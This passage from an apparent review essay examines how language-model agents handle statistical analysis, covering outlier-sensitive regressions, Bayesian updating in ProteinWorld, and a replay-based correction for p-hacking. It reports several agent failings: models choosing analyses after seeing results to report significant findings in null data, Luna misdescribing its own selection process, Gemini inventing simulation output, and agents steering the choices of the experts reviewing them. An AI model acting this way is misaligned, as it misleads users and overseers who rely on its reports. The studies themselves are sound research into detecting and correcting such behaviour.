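In one P-Bench task, the agent must determine whether tumours with more mutations differ in purity, the share of cancer cells in a sample. A few outliers dominate the data. GPT-5.4 identified them, ran a linear regression anyway and reported a highly significant association. A Spearman test, which uses ranks to limit the influence of outliers, doesn't reject the null hypothesis.

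Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found the same gap between diagnosis and action in another task. They asked 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models to write code that predicts which children reported to a child-protection hotline will be reported again. The predictions would help staff decide which cases to investigate, so they should estimate a child's risk *without* an investigation. But the records include children whose families, after an investigation, received services that may have lowered the children's risk. One solution is to train only on uninvestigated cases, provided that the recorded variables capture the relevant differences between investigated and uninvestigated cases.

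Without a hint, the six older models never dealt with this problem. Five newer models, tested after they became available in September 2026, dealt with it in 23% of their responses. They did better on a similar employment task (78%) and much worse on a healthcare one (2%). In 86 of the newer models' 150 responses to the child-welfare task, the explanation acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not adequately address this.

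The newer models wrote suitable code almost every time when given a few sentences about how the agency would use the predictions and how investigations might affect outcomes. They evidently had the knowledge but didn't apply it without that context. A lifelong agent could supply some of the context from its own records. The task is also a practical example of the reference-class problem, because the agent has to decide which past cases resemble the one it must predict.

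### Updating by Bayes' rule

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models can update their beliefs correctly as evidence accumulates. They first looked for Dutch books. They asked three models for the probabilities of future events and checked for three errors:

- giving different probabilities to two wordings of the same event
- giving an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it
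- giving a complete set of mutually exclusive events probabilities that don't add up to 1

There were ten scenarios for each error. Almost every model made each error more than half the time when each question came in a separate conversation. When the related questions came in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. Even a tiny inconsistency allows a Dutch book, so these rates don't measure how large the errors were. They still matter to a lifelong agent that starts a new conversation for each problem. Filbry and colleagues recommend that such agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs.

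The next tests compared the models' posteriors with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. In 20 questions, a model had to identify an animal. The calculation used the model's own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer, so it tested only whether the model's beliefs were consistent with each other. In ProteinWorld, a simulated laboratory, a model had up to six experiments to work out which of eight invented proteins it was studying. Here the researchers supplied all the probabilities.

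Filbry and colleagues measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = the sum over hypotheses of P × ln(P / Q),

where P is the correct posterior probability of a hypothesis and Q is the model's. It is zero if the two distributions match. It becomes very large if the model nearly rules out a hypothesis that is still plausible.

In an example with four proteins, equally likely at first, one measurement has a probability density of 0.354 under the first protein and 0.012 under its only serious rival. The evidence therefore favours the first protein by about 29 to 1, and its correct posterior probability is 96.7%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave it 64.3%, as if the evidence favoured it by less than 2 to 1. The divergence between the model's answer and the correct posterior is about 0.32. With reasoning switched on, the model wrote out the calculation and got 96.7%.

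The full experiments gave similar results. Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested soon strayed far from the correct posteriors in both settings. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answers in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten of the 20 questions. Most of the remaining ProteinWorld errors were arithmetic mistakes. The models also often used thousands of words to recheck a correct answer.

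An agent that updates poorly may also choose poor experiments, because it picks each one based on its current beliefs. To measure the combined effect, the researchers compared the models with an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. By the end, the models without reasoning gave the true answer a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points below the exact agent's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent in the simple ProteinWorld.

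This gap reflects both bad choices of experiment and bad use of the results. ProteinWorld has six experiments and six turns, so an agent that never repeats an experiment runs all of them, and any gap that remains on average must come from its updating. The comparison therefore shows that bad updating hurts performance, but not how much of the gap comes from choosing the wrong experiments.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the posterior, so even the reference answer comes from simulation. The next table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in a small example, with the divergence calculated from the formula above. The calculation replaces the two zeros with one in a million, the floor used by Filbry and colleagues.

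| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |
| Divergence | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

In the first attempt, Gemini correctly worked out that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one and made up the output. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it ruled out two proteins even though there was a 42% chance that one of them was the right one. Bayes' rule could never have raised their probability above zero, which is the danger that Cromwell's rule guards against. When Gemini was given a Python environment, it wrote and ran a correct simulation.

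Gemini chose, without being told to, to run a simulation instead of using a formula. This was a choice of method at run time, but only between ways of calculating a posterior. Newer models may do better without code, since Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and the study included no GPT or Claude models.

### Choosing an analysis after seeing the results

An agent that can run any test correctly can still mislead if it chooses which one to report after seeing the results. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a p-value of 0.05 or less 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, and GPT-6-Luna for 97 of 99 data sets.

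Luna's data sets described a trial of an employment programme, with nine outcomes measured at two dates. An agent that tested each of the 18 measurements once would find a p-value below 5% in at most about 60% of such data sets, so Luna must also have tried different groups of participants or different regressions. Each test was sound on its own, because Luna's saved programs rejected the null hypothesis only 4% to 6% of the time when the researchers ran them on new data with no effects.

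Human researchers also choose analyses in this way, but nobody can erase their memories and make them start again. An agent's user can do exactly that, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value:

1. Run the agent on the full data and save its analysis, its code and its p-value, p.
2. Draw many smaller samples from the data and run the saved code on each. Call a sample favourable if its p-value is no higher than p.
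3. Reset the agent and run it with the original prompt on some samples of each kind. Record how often it picks the same analysis on favourable samples (a) and on the others (b).
4. Calculate the corrected p-value:

corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

If the null hypothesis is true, a share p of all data sets will be favourable. The bottom of the fraction is therefore the probability that the agent picks this analysis, and the top is the probability that it picks the analysis *and* gets a result this good. The selection multiplier is the corrected p-value divided by the original. A multiplier of 1 means the results didn't affect the choice.

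The Belgian coin shows how the correction works. An agent that sees more heads than tails and then chooses a one-sided test gets a p-value of 0.033. It would choose this test for every favourable data set and for about half of all data sets from a fair coin, so the multiplier is 1/0.5 = 2. The corrected p-value is 0.066, the same as the two-sided one.

Gunsilius and colleagues tried the correction on Luna's simulated trials and on data from three published economics studies. In the economics data, they first shuffled the treatment labels or added an imaginary treatment so that there was no effect to find.

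| Data | Agent's own p-value below 5% | Still significant after correction | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98% | 5% | 5% by design |
| Real data, no effect | 97% | 6% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49% | 79% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 88% | 99% |

The correction removes nearly all of the excess false alarms, but it has less power than a test chosen in advance. In the simulated trials with no effect, the median multiplier was 19, so a typical reported p-value would have to be below about 0.003 to stay under 5% after correction.

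The method also takes a lot of computation, since the simulated trials with no effect took up to 640 replays for each analysis. In 19 of the 99 cases, no replay picked the original analysis again, so the researchers couldn't estimate a corrected p-value. The guarantee assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately, that its habits on small samples resemble its habits on the full data, and that nobody revises the prompt after seeing results. A lifelong agent would have to restore its memory to its state before the analysis, because an agent that remembered the first result would not be choosing afresh.

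In one application, Luna analysed survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank. It ran the same regression on six questions about welfare and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which linked more immigration to less support for helping the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. Luna picked this analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable replays and 32 of 500 other replays. This gives a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.0299, which is still significant at 5%.

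During that analysis, Luna described its further regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model", but the replays contradict this. Agents in the study also sometimes corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but that didn't solve the problem, because they had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data. It is therefore better to check what an agent does when the data change than to rely on its account of its own restraint.

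Models also differ in how they select analyses, and their behaviour changes quickly. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result was favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which agents adopted political views before analysing the immigration data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found that it significantly increased that support. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned views. Yet Luna found something significant in 97 of 99 empty data sets, so a model unaffected by one kind of pressure may still be affected by another.

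### Experts who follow the agent

Human review may not catch these choices. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic studied expert analysts working with agents that had randomly assigned preferences about the analysis. Zhang and Coston report that the experts followed those preferences in 86% of choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting, and in 92% of choices about the outcome measure alone.

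Because the agents' preferences were random, good advice alone can't explain the 86% agreement. If each choice had two options and the agent was equally likely to favour either, an expert who ignored the agent would still agree with it half the time. On that assumption, the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices. An agent that habitually prefers one family of methods could therefore pass that preference on to the people who are supposed to check its work.

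### Choosing between the two families

P-Bench and ProteinWorld both specify which family of methods the agent must use. P-Bench requires a p-value and a verdict at the 5% level, so an agent that analysed the Belgian coin and answered only that the coin was 68% likely to be fair would get no credit. ProteinWorld requires a posterior, and the researchers supply the prior. An agent could score perfectly on both without being able to tell which kind of answer a new problem needs.

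Miao and colleagues acknowledge that P-Bench doesn't test the choice of threshold, corrections for multiple tests or Bayesian evidence. These omissions matter more once the benchmark's format becomes a training target. Training rewarded Fisher-R1 for reporting p-values and applying a 5% threshold, regardless of the sample size or the number of earlier tests. This fixed policy leads to Lindley's paradox and a growing number of false alarms.

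A designer could test how an agent chooses between the methods by using the three versions of the coin that landed heads 8 times in 10, which differ only in what the agent knows about the bag. Kyburg's agent would change its method from one version to the next, while a strict Bayesian would change only the prior. The designer could score bets on later tosses, which would reward accuracy, or count false alarms over thousands of coins, which would reward error control. An agent might rank first on one score and last on the other, so the designer would have to decide what makes a method good before running the test.
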